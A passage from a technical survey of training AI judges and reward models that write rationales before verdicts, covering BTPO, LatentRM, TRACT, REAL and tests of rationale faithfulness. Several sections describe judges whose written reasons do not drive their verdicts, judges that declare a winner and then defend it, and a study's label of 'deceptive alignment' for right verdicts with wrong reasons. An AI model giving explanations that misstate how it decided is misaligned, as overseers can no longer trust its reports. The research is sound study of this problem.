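| Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
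| Bradley-Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with untrained rationales | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

Untrained rationales add at most 0.9 points to the Bradley-Terry model, while BTPO adds between 1.3 and 4.4. This suggests that training the judge to write rationales, or to score responses after them, helps. Separating the two effects would take a version of BTPO that trains only the "Yes" probabilities.

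Removing the misalignment weight lowers the mathematics score by 19.5 points. This shows that the loss needs something to stop training from lowering it indefinitely, a weaker conclusion than that of Feng and colleagues, who take the result as evidence for building the Bradley-Terry model into the objective. Without the weight, the gradient is that of log p₋ − log p₊, which training can lower without limit by driving p₋ towards zero. Every comparison then keeps a weight of 1, including those the judge already gets right. Other losses also prevent this. The expected-error loss, for example, would replace the weight 1 − P with P(1 − P), and comparing it with BTPO would test whether the log itself helps.

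### Why the GRPO baselines did so badly

The gaps between BTPO and GRPO are the largest in the results and the hardest to interpret. On instruction following and mathematics, 15 of the 16 GRPO results lie between 50% and 53.7%, and the other is 58.4%.

Feng and colleagues reported any accuracy below 50% as 50%, and attribute such scores mainly to formatting errors. A reported 50.0% can therefore come from a judge that guesses or from one that often fails to give a readable verdict. BTPO can't produce formatting errors, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the output format.

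To rule out formatting as the cause, they tested a published *RM-R1* judge, built on Qwen2.5 7B and already trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on mathematics. Fine-tuning it further on each dataset left the first two scores unchanged and raised the third to 55.9%. They conclude that the fault lies in treating preference as a text-generation task. But training on thousands of new comparisons should have changed the accuracy at least slightly, so the further training may not have worked.

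Song and colleagues' results also count against that conclusion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the table, as a pointwise judge using GRPO without supervised fine-tuning, with a reward that included a penalty for badly formatted output. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 40.1 to 64.8. With a 32-billion-parameter base model and the same training data, their judge averaged 77.1 on two benchmarks, compared with 71.6 for a Bradley-Terry model. So a pointwise judge trained with GRPO can outperform the conventional reward model, at least with a larger base model and a reward based on groups of scores. A fairer baseline for BTPO would keep its yes-or-no question and use GRPO to reward rationales that put the two "Yes" probabilities in the right order.

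Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In the comparison with *RM-R1*, BTPO on Qwen2.5 7B scores 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics, but in the full results it scores 60.1% and 87.6%. The 61.4% matches the full results for Llama 3.2 3B and the 85.4% matches those for Qwen2.5 3B, so a copying error is possible. BTPO is far ahead of GRPO with either set of scores, but its lead over the Bradley-Terry model on mathematics is 3.1 points with the full results and 0.9 with the scores from the *RM-R1* comparison.

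The tests also leave out the averaging that motivates the method. Feng and colleagues judge each response from a single greedy rationale to keep the amount of computation realistic. In the worked example, sampling one rationale per response ranks the two responses correctly for three of the four possible pairs of rationales, whereas the averages of 0.7 and 0.4 always rank them correctly. Song and colleagues found that averaging helps pointwise judges considerably. Their largest judge rose from 77.2 with one score per response to 79.6 with two and 81.4 with eight, partly because ties fell from 8.2% of comparisons to 0.47%. BTPO's probabilities would rarely tie, so BTPO might gain less from averaging.

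Feng and colleagues report only accuracy, which depends on which of the two "Yes" probabilities is larger, not on their ratio. They do not test whether BTPO's preference probabilities are calibrated, though a log loss should encourage calibration.

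## Rationales that feed a numerical score

BTPO takes its score from the probability of the word "Yes". In a judge with a score head, a generator writes the rationale and the head computes one real number for each response.

A score head's output carries more information than a written verdict or score. Written scores often tie, as they did for the pointwise judges of Whitehouse and colleagues, and a judge that has written its reasoning usually assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict token. A score head can put two responses 0.3 apart after one rationale and 3 apart after another, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to verdict probabilities of 0.57 and 0.95. A developer can also train the head by ordinary differentiation.

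Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write scores after its reasoning, and trained a score head that took the same reasoning as input, up to where the written scores began. They measured agreement with the human ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The score head agreed markedly better than the written scores throughout training.

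### Separate objectives for the two parts

Early versions of this design trained the generator to imitate supplied critiques and the score head to predict preferences. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) describes a model that writes a critique of one response and then computes a reward from the prompt, response and critique. At test time, the model can sample several critiques and average the rewards.

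The average score lead can favour one response while the preference probability, which averages the verdict probabilities, favours the other. Suppose three pairs of critiques give response A leads of 2, 2 and −5 over response B. The average lead is −0.33, which favours B, but the average verdict probability for A is 0.59. One extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones in an average of scores, whereas a verdict probability has limited influence because it must lie between 0 and 1.

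The imitation loss doesn't measure whether a critique is useful to the score head, so a critique can closely resemble the teacher's and still leave out the one fact that decides the comparison. The score head may also learn from better critiques than it receives in use. *MM-RLHF* trains its score head on critiques expanded from human annotations, but at test time the head receives critiques generated by the model.

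*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) measured the effect of such a mismatch in a judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's rationales to write a rationale and then a score from 1 to 5. When the judge read GPT-4's rationales for its training examples, its scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.12. The error rose to 0.63 when it read its own rationales for the same examples, because it had learned to recover the score from GPT-4's text.

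A bad rationale can be worse than none. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model without critiques scored 64% on difficult chat comparisons, 60% on safety and 55% on reasoning. With critiques from a weak chat model, those scores fell to 49%, 39% and 43%. Its very low scores on ordinary chat and on another benchmark rose, however. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all three figures. The weak critiques changed a 35-billion-parameter reward model's scores in the same three categories by at most about two points.

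### The likelihood of a ranking

Lee and colleagues train both parts of their judge, LatentRM, to maximise the probability of the human ranking. The generator reads a prompt with all the candidate responses, writes criteria for the task, then evaluates each response and gives it a written score from 0 to 10. The scoring model starts as a copy of the generator, with a randomly initialised score head in place of the layer that predicts words. It reads the whole text and computes each response's score s from its internal state just before that response's written score. This means s can't be copied from that written score, though it can depend on the scores written for earlier responses.

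Number the k responses from best to worst according to the human ranking y*. The Plackett-Luce model gives this ranking the probability

p(y*|x,z) = Π_{i=1}^{k} exp(s_i) / Σ_{j=i}^{k} exp(s_j).

Each factor is the probability of choosing one response from those not yet ranked. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring one is chosen first with probability 0.665, and the second is then chosen over the third with probability 0.731. The ranking therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.486. With two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(s_1 − s_2). If people ranked some responses as equal, Lee and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the strict rankings consistent with those ties.

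To raise the log probability of the ranking, training pushes each response's score by 1 minus a sum of probabilities. The sum adds up the probability the model gave that response in each choice, up to and including the one where it should have been picked. In the example, the pushes are +0.335 for the best response, +0.024 for the middle one and −0.359 for the worst. The middle response's score barely moves because the model gives that response too much probability in the first choice and too little in the second, by almost the same amount.

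### One loss for both parts

Lee and colleagues use the evidence lower bound to maximise the log of the ranking's average probability across rationales. For the bound's distribution over rationales, q, they choose the judge's own distribution p(z|x), which turns the bound into the per-rationale log loss. They decided against a separate model that writes rationales after seeing the label, because training another language model takes a lot of compute and that model might invent a justification for any label.

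The generator and the scoring model have separate weights, θ and φ, so the loss has two gradients:

∇_φ loss = −E_z[∇_φ log p_φ(y*|x,z)]

∇_θ loss = −E_z[log p_φ(y*|x,z) ∇_θ log p_θ(z|x)].

The scoring model trains by supervised learning on the rationales the generator currently produces, so it never trains on better rationales than it will receive in use. The generator trains by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log probability that the scoring model assigns to the human ranking.

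In each training step, the generator writes eight new rationales per prompt at temperature 1. The scoring model computes the log probability of the human ranking after each rationale, and the rationale's advantage is that log probability minus the mean of the eight. The step then updates both the generator and the scoring model. A rationale that breaks the required format gets an advantage 1 below the lowest advantage among the valid rationales. If all eight break the format, each gets an advantage of −1.

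Suppose, with four rationales and two responses, that the preferred response leads by 2, 1, 1 and −3.

| Lead of the preferred response | Log probability of the label | Generator's advantage | Push on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | +0.82 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −0.31 | +0.64 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.31 | +0.64 | 0.27 |
| −3 | −3.05 | −2.10 | 0.95 |

A right-or-wrong reward would treat the three successful rationales alike, while the log probability gives the clearest one a slightly higher reward. Most of the generator's update, however, goes toward making the rationale that led the scoring model to the wrong order less likely. That rationale also causes the largest change in the scoring model, because the per-rationale log loss trains the model to produce the right order whichever rationale it is given.

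### LatentRM against three other designs

Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three alternatives from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The scalar model scores each response separately, without a rationale. The generative model writes its scores in words and trains with Kendall's τ as its reward. The multitask model has the same two parts as LatentRM and the same loss for its scoring model, but its generator's reward is based on the τ of its written scores. Comparing it with LatentRM therefore nearly isolates the effect of the generator's reward, although the baselines also had a small KL penalty and the algorithm for LatentRM has none.

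The data came from five collections covering general requests, mathematics, science and code, safety, and adversarial comparisons. Lee and colleagues started with 80,000 examples and discarded the 40% that small networks could most easily predict from surface features of the text. They trained on 43,201 of the rest and tested on the other 4,799. Because the test set was also filtered, the scalar model may be at a disadvantage if it relies on such features.

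| | Scalar | Generative | Multitask | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, all test data | −1.175 | – | −1.053 | −1.031 |
| Log-likelihood, safety | −0.109 | – | −0.142 | −0.199 |
| Kendall's τ, all test data | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Kendall's τ, safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| RM-Bench accuracy | 75.7% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| PPE Correctness accuracy | 65.8% | 64.0% | 71.9% | 72.1% |

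RM-Bench and PPE Correctness contain comparisons from outside the training collections. Adding a score head to a generator clearly helps on PPE Correctness, where both two-part models beat the generative model by about eight points. Reasoning helps most where style is misleading, as on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where LatentRM scores 81.3% and the scalar model 61.6%. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, the scalar model does better, scoring 64.1% to LatentRM's 55.4%.

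The evidence that a shared objective beats separate ones is much weaker. PPE Correctness has about 12,500 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of at least 0.4 points, so LatentRM's lead of 0.2 points over the multitask model means little. Its lead of 1.1 points on RM-Bench is more convincing, and it is ahead in all four of that benchmark's subject areas. But each model was trained only once, with the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

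The reported log-likelihoods are also values of log p(y*|x,z), each conditional on a sampled rationale, whereas the method set out to maximise the marginal log-likelihood, which takes the log after averaging over rationales. LatentRM, unlike the multitask model, trains its generator directly on the reported quantity. Averaging before taking the log would raise each model's figure by an unknown amount that depends on how much its scores vary between rationales. If it added 0.02 for LatentRM and 0.05 for the multitask model, their order would reverse. The gaps that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured on mathematics problems were much larger than 0.022, so the 0.022 difference between the two models could easily disappear.

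On the safety data, where every comparison has two responses, LatentRM's τ of 0.850 means it chose the right one about 92.5% of the time, against 96.5% for the scalar model. Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM concentrates on the general and mathematics data, which make up 70% of the training set. The other models had the same mixture, so the proportions alone can't explain the difference. It may come from the reward, because general and mathematics prompts often have four or more responses, and the log probability of a long ranking can vary widely, which produces large advantages. The multitask model's reward is Kendall's τ, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a ranking of two responses counts about as much as a ranking of eight. The weakness may also be specific to this dataset, since LatentRM scored 95.1% on the safety part of RM-Bench, the best of the four models.

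### Using the scores to train another model

Lee and colleagues then used each judge's rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model for 100 steps of GRPO. A larger Qwen model compared the chat models' responses to 200 prompts from each of the five collections, with a correction for its preference for long answers. The chat model trained with LatentRM's rewards won 56.9% of comparisons against the chat model before GRPO, 58.5% against the one trained with the scalar model's rewards, 51.5% against the one trained with the generative model's and 52.0% against the one trained with the multitask model's.

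With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so LatentRM is clearly a better source of rewards than the scalar model in this experiment, but there is little evidence that it beats the other two judges that reason. The chat model trained with LatentRM wrote the shortest answers of the four trained models, averaging 1,289 tokens, so it did not win by writing more. It did worse than the chat model trained with the multitask judge on safety and adversarial prompts.

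### When the written scores are wrong

LatentRM produces one set of scores in the generator's text and another from the score head. When the written scores ranked the worst response above the best, LatentRM's score head often corrected the order, while the multitask model's did so far less often. Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM uses the reasoning as evidence and doesn't just repeat the written scores.

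The comparison has a selection problem. The multitask model rewards its generator for correct written scores, so the remaining mistakes are probably concentrated in hard comparisons. LatentRM doesn't reward correct written scores, so its mistakes may also occur in easy comparisons, where a score head that reads the responses can easily get the answer right despite the wrong written scores. Testing both score heads on the same comparisons, with the same wrong scores in the text, would remove this difference.

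### Distance on a scale from 1 to 5

Rankings don't show how good a response is in absolute terms. Some datasets instead label each response with a score from 1 to 5. Judges are usually trained on these labels with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log probability of the labelled score. Chiang and colleagues address a weakness of this loss, which is that it treats the five scores as unrelated categories. Suppose the label is 1 and two judges each give it a probability of 0.6, but one puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 2 and the other puts it on 5. Both judges get the same loss, even though 5 is much further from the label than 2.

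| Judge's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 2 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 5 | 0.51 | 2.6 | 2.56 |

Cross-entropy can't distinguish a near miss from the worst possible one. Chiang and colleagues therefore compute the expected score after a rationale,

ŷ_z = Σ_{v=1}^{5} v p(v|x,z),

and penalise its squared distance from the label. This needs no separate score head, because the probabilities of the five digits supply the number. Squared error has a blind spot of its own. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 has an expected score of 3, so its squared error is zero when the label is 3. The full TRACT loss, (ŷ_z − y*)² − log p(z|x) − log p(y*|x,z), keeps the cross-entropy term, which would penalise that judge heavily.

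The judge first learns from GPT-4's rationales, then writes its own for each of about 100,000 training examples. Chiang and colleagues replace the judge's scores with the correct ones and train a fresh copy of the original model on the result. This removed the mismatch described above. The new judge's error was 0.45 both with the rationales it had trained on and with its own. But the method doesn't select rationales, so one that supports a score of 2 stays in the training data even if the correct score is 5.

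The next table gives the average correlation between judge and reference scores on four benchmarks, for judges built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Rationales in training | Loss on the score | Score used in testing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Squared error | Expected | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Squared error and cross-entropy | Expected | 0.556 |
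| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.521 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Expected | 0.617 |
| The judge's own (TRACT) | Squared error and cross-entropy | Expected | 0.650 |

When the judge uses its own rationales, most of the improvement comes from replacing the score it writes with the expected score, which requires no change in training. Training on squared error adds a further 0.033. Writing a rationale adds only 0.027 over answering immediately, and GPT-4's rationales make the judge worse than having none. Training on cross-entropy first and then on squared error alone damaged the rationales. The judge often failed to end them properly, and in one rationale it wrote "Score 5" halfway through but finished with a 4.

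### Squared error and variation between rationales

Squared error has its own version of the gap between the per-rationale and marginal losses:

E_z[(ŷ_z − y*)²] = (E_z[ŷ_z] − y*)² + Var_z(ŷ_z).

Suppose half of a judge's rationales lead to an expected score of 2 and half to 4, and the label is 3. The average score is right, but the average squared error is 1. Squared error computed separately for each rationale therefore penalises disagreement between them, as the per-rationale log loss does.

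Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, minimise this per-rationale squared error on rationales that the current judge writes. Their reward for a rationale is

r_z = −(ŷ_z − y*)² + λ log p(y*|x,z),

and the gradient of its average is

E_z[r_z ∇ log p(z|x) + ∇r_z].

These are the same two parts as in LatentRM, but here one set of weights produces both the rationale and the score. TRACT trains the score in a similar way but has no term that favours the rationales with better scores.

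With Mistral, the method raised a TRACT judge's average correlation from 0.632 to 0.679, while reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reached 0.641. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method reached 0.670, compared with 0.631 for TRACT and 0.632 for the right-or-wrong reward. All of the gain came on benchmarks unlike the training data, and correlation fell slightly for both models on the benchmark closest to that data.

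Squared error alone doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the judge's most probable score, the correlation was only 0.634. Many rationales led to the same whole number and so earned the same reward, even when their score probabilities differed. Using the expected score can give such rationales different rewards, for example when one leads to 4.99 and another to 4.70.

Most of the improvement seems to come from training the rationale. The judge reached 0.673 without the ∇r_z term, 0.679 with a weight of 0.01 on it, and 0.667 with the full weight from the derivation. Tang and colleagues also found that a small weight worked best for short answers. The number of rationales mattered more than the weight. Sixteen per example gave 0.679, but four gave 0.637, barely above the starting point.

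Sampling more rationales at test time hardly helps this judge. Averaging its scores over ten rationales raised the correlation from 0.679 to 0.681 and lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.968 to 0.964. By the identity above, such a small drop in error implies that scores for the same response vary by only about 0.1 points between rationales. Almost all of the judge's remaining error comes from mistakes it makes whichever rationale it writes.

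### A score head without a rationale

The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is a trained head on a 27-billion-parameter model. It reads the question and the response once and outputs a probability for each possible verdict, such as "correct" and "incorrect". It writes no rationales to average over, but the developers do average over the order of the options.

The judge's developers do test calibration, which Lee and colleagues don't measure directly for LatentRM. While the judge supplied rewards for training on mathematics problems, its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average. The difference was 0.141 when the developers instead used probabilities from the next-token predictions of the judge's base model. A separately trained readout can therefore be better calibrated than verdict tokens, at least in one training run on mathematics. The result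 doesn't show whether a rationale would improve a score head's calibration or make the head overconfident, as reasoning often does with verdict tokens.

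## Whether the objective makes the rationale matter

It is tempting to think that a judge trained on the marginal loss will write rationales that explain its verdicts. The argument has four premises:

1. The marginal loss falls when the preference probability of the labelled verdict y* rises.
2. That probability is an average over rationales, so training makes rationales that lead to y* more common.
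3. A rationale leads to y* because of the reasons it gives.
4. Reasons that keep leading to the labelled verdict are the reasons people had for it.

If all four were true, the trained judge would write down people's reasons and decide because of them.

The claim about the loss is true by definition, but training favours rationales leading to y* only if some rationales lead to it more often than others.

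The argument fails because it assumes that a rationale affects the judge's verdict through the reasons it gives, while the loss uses only the probabilities of rationales and verdicts. The claim about people's reasons also fails whenever a simpler cue predicts the label. For example, if annotators tend to prefer long responses, a rationale that praises length will often lead to the right verdict.

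### Three judges with the same marginal loss

Take the prompt that asked for two ocean species, where people preferred response A because B named three. Suppose each of three judges writes one of two rationales:

- On 81.25% of runs: "A is the better answer. The user asked for two species, and B names three."
- On 18.75% of runs: "B is the better answer. It gives the user more to choose from."

The weighing judge bases its verdict on the second sentence of its rationale, giving A a probability of 0.98 if that sentence mentions the limit of two and 0.02 if it praises the longer list. The indifferent judge gives A a probability of 0.8 after either rationale. The declaring judge names a response in its first sentence and then adds a reason. Its verdict matches that response with probability 0.98, whatever the reason.

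All three have a preference probability of 0.8 for A. The table gives their losses. The joint loss uses the first rationale as the supplied one.

| | Marginal loss | Expected-error loss | Per-rationale log loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing judge | 0.223 | 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.228 |
| Indifferent judge | 0.223 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.431 |
| Declaring judge | 0.223 | 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.228 |

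The per-rationale log loss is lower for the indifferent judge than for the other two, because it penalises any difference in the verdict between rationales. The joint loss is lower for the judges whose verdict follows from the text, but only because someone has supplied a rationale that supports the label.

The weighing judge and the declaring judge write the same rationales equally often and then give the same verdict probabilities. Every loss in the table is computed from these probabilities, so none can distinguish the two judges. Having a score head make the decision would not help, since it can use the first sentence as easily as the second. Xu similarly concludes that verdict-token probabilities can't show how a judge that reasons first made its decision.

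To tell the two judges apart, one has to give them a text that neither would write, such as "A is the better answer. B gives the user more to choose from." The weighing judge will almost always pick B, and the declaring judge will almost always pick A.

Although their losses are equal, the judges would not all change in the same way during training. The marginal loss makes the weighing and declaring judges write the first rationale more often. For the indifferent judge, it does not on average change how often each rationale is written, and only raises the probability of A after both. A judge that starts out ignoring its rationale may therefore continue to ignore it.

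### Agreement with the judge's own verdict

Researchers measure three properties of judges' rationales. Agreement with the verdict is how often a reader can infer the verdict from the rationale. Agreement with human reasons is how many of the annotators' points the rationale contains. Causal effect is how much the verdict changes when someone changes the rationale.

In the example, a reader would infer the right verdict from 98% of the rationales written by the weighing and declaring judges, and from 69% of those written by the indifferent judge. All three judges agree equally well with human reasons because they write the same text. Only changing the stated reason distinguishes the weighing judge from the other two.

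*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve general-purpose models, used as judges, write rationales that agree with their verdicts. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator recorded a preference and a written reason on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. People read 390 of the judges' rationales, without the request or the responses, and said which response each one supported. When the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from 2%.

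When a judge disagrees with people, its rationale therefore usually gives a coherent case for its own choice. This is evidence that few of these judges resemble the indifferent judge, but a weighing judge and a declaring judge would both produce the same result.

The rationales did contain some information about whether the verdict was right. Mikhailov and colleagues used a language model that tests whether one text implies another to estimate how much of the annotator's reasoning each rationale covered. The average score was between 36 and 39 for right verdicts and between 21 and 23 for wrong ones. A judge whose rationales cover more of the annotator's reasoning does not necessarily write rationales that agree better with its own verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first of the twelve judges on coverage but eighth on this agreement. However, the researchers did not check the coverage scores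 against human readings, and they counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from a single annotator's label.

### Agreement with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures more closely how well a judge's reasons agree with human ones. It takes 250 comparisons from each of four HelpSteer3 domains and uses GPT-5 to split each annotator's explanation into separate points. The judge lists five reasons before its verdict. Another model matches these one to one with the human points, and the score is the share of human points matched.

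One request was for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response experts preferred. o3's rationale matched three of the four expert points and included the other response's excess length and failure to name the product. o3-mini's rationale matched none of the expert points. It listed the preferred response's emoji and heading as strengths. The heading claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but o3-mini did not check their length. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4.

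Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their score does not measure deception. o3-mini may actually have chosen the response because of its emoji and heading, in which case its rationale accurately described a poor judgment.

They also trained two versions of the judge with GRPO, one with a right-or-wrong reward and the other with a combined reward that also depended on matching the human points. During training, the two versions chose the labelled response almost equally often. The table shows how their rationales differed. CW-Atomic is a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, and one-sided praise means praising one response without comparing it to the other.

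| | Human points found, HelpSteer3 | Human points found, CW-Atomic | Reasons with one-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

These two judges are close to a real case of the three-judge example, because they have nearly the same expected-error loss on the training data but very different rationales. Their accuracy on new data differed. With a 30-billion-parameter base model, the judge trained on the combined reward scored 82.0% on JudgeBench and the other scored 75.7%. But the combined reward also passed on information from the annotators' explanations, which could improve the judge's verdicts whether or not those verdicts depend on its written reasons.

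The rise in one-sided praise suggests that the right-or-wrong reward moved the judge towards declaring a winner and then defending it. The evidence is only suggestive because the researchers examined the text but did not intervene on it.

### Causal effect on the verdict

The clearest evidence on causal effect comes from puzzle-solving models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each token and force it to answer. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k of the T reasoning tokens, their measure is

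CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T).

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and is taken here between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities p_k and p_T. CIR is near zero if the answer was already settled when the reasoning began.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 40 tasks, with rewards only for the final answer. During training, CIR, which measures the reasoning's causal effect on the answer, fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for an outside model to work out the answer from the reasoning. Where the reasoning ended up with little causal effect and little usable information, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. On the other tasks, accuracy was 0.18 higher when the model was trained with reasoning than when it was trained to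 answer directly.

Tasks that began with a low CIR tended to end with a low CIR (rank correlation 0.40). This fits the prediction that training does little to make a model use its reasoning if the model ignores it at the start, although a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions.

CIR needs care when applied to judges, and Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with more than two possible answers. As a model works through a puzzle, the probability of the answer can rise from almost 0 to almost 1, which gives a divergence of up to 0.69 with natural logarithms. A pairwise judge that stays at 0.5 until its last word and then becomes certain would score only 0.22. The measure also depends on when the judge commits, regardless of why. A declaring judge could raise its score by writing several paragraphs of filler and naming the winner at the end.

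A rationale can affect the verdict even when the model commits to one early. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studies a fact-checking model that can fill in its text in any order. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification around it, 44% of the justifications supported the right answer instead. In normal use, the model settled on a verdict within its first few steps, but the verdict still depended strongly on the quality of the justification because the model kept conditioning on what it had written.

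A test can also change the input and let the judge write its own rationale. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same model, labelled as if one came from a language model and the other from an older extraction program. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, they saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels.

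After this correction, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with an ordinary prompt, although the summaries had not changed. Some of these changes may come from asking again, and repeating the question with the labels unchanged would measure this. The ordinary prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the first verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a similar influence from invented dates, with judges favouring responses labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950.

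Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this would mean a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower between two explanations of the same pair of summaries, which is implausible. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define. A second measure, which is easier to interpret, is how often explanations used language that fitted the label when the verdict was unchanged. This happened in about 43% of one judge's explanations, 25% to 35% of another's, and at most 10% for each of the other three.

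Reading a rationale is a poor substitute for these interventions. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), language models rated how much each step of a chain of thought contributed to the outcome. The best model scored 0.080 against the measured importance, although noise in the measurements limited the highest achievable score to about 0.6.

Mukherjee and Sitaram changed verdicts by editing the internal activations of 41 judges, but they distinguish between showing that something can change a verdict and showing that the judge used it to reach one. The same caution applies to edited rationales, because text that a judge would never write may affect it in ways that its own text does not.

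### Whether a rationale helps at all

If training a judge directly for the verdict works as well as training it to reason first, faithfulness matters less, because the developer can leave the rationale out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning improved their judgments most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check something. On safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made judgments worse, in some cases by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

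The results in *PRIMEAPE* are mixed too. Asking for rationales raised the average macro-F1 score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion in a separate call. (Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on the labels A, B and tie.) The gain in joint calls came mainly from three weak judges that gave valid verdicts more often when asked for rationales, while six of the other nine scored lower.

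*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* concerns ratings of critiques in fields such as philosophy and decision theory, where answers can't be checked automatically. It compares ratings from a single forward pass, in which the model gives a number immediately, with ratings averaged over three chains of thought. The table shows each method's error in ranking critiques, measured against expert ratings.

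| | Forward pass | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Reasoning reduced the error by 8% for Qwen and 23% for Opus. The forward-pass figure for Opus is approximate, because the developers had no access to its token probabilities and averaged eight written ratings instead.

They then fine-tuned Qwen to rate critiques in a single pass, because they had expert ratings but few written explanations, and because sampling several chains of thought per critique takes a lot of compute and is noisy. On one split of the data, the error on new critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three epochs, and to 0.053 in a longer run of twelve. Training therefore helped this model much more than reasoning did.

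The developers did not train a judge that reasons, though the marginal loss would have let them do so without reference explanations. Their data would therefore suit a direct comparison between judges that reason and judges that don't. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of pairwise judge and found that the rationale made a large difference on one benchmark and almost none on another.

### Remedies and their costs

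One remedy is to reward rationales that match human reasons. For their combined reward, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a right-or-wrong reward by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons. At each reason that matches a human point, average precision takes the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the first and second match, it is 0.5, so the judge gets a higher reward for putting matching reasons first.

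Multiplying the two rewards matters because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them. In the three-judge example, suppose the rationale about the limit of two earns 1 and the other earns 0. The average product is then 0.80 for the weighing and declaring judges and 0.65 for the indifferent one. The reward is therefore higher for verdicts that follow from the text, but it is still the same for the weighing judge and the declaring one.

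The main cost is human annotation. For the creative-writing test set, three people annotated each of 350 comparisons, and only 207 remained after the researchers removed those with disagreements. Training also needs another model to match the reasons in every sampled rationale. The judge gets no reward for a sound reason that the annotator did not mention. It also gets no penalty for adding bad reasons at the end of the list, because the researchers did not limit the list's length during training. The improvement on creative writing was small, from 0.239 to 0.253, which suggests that the judge mostly learned the kinds of points that HelpSteer3 annotators make.

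A second remedy makes the judge commit to its evidence before it reaches a verdict. In Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference protocol, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supported by quotations. It then scores the summaries from these notes alone, which it can no longer edit, and the scores determine the ranking. After the labels were corrected, judges using this protocol changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

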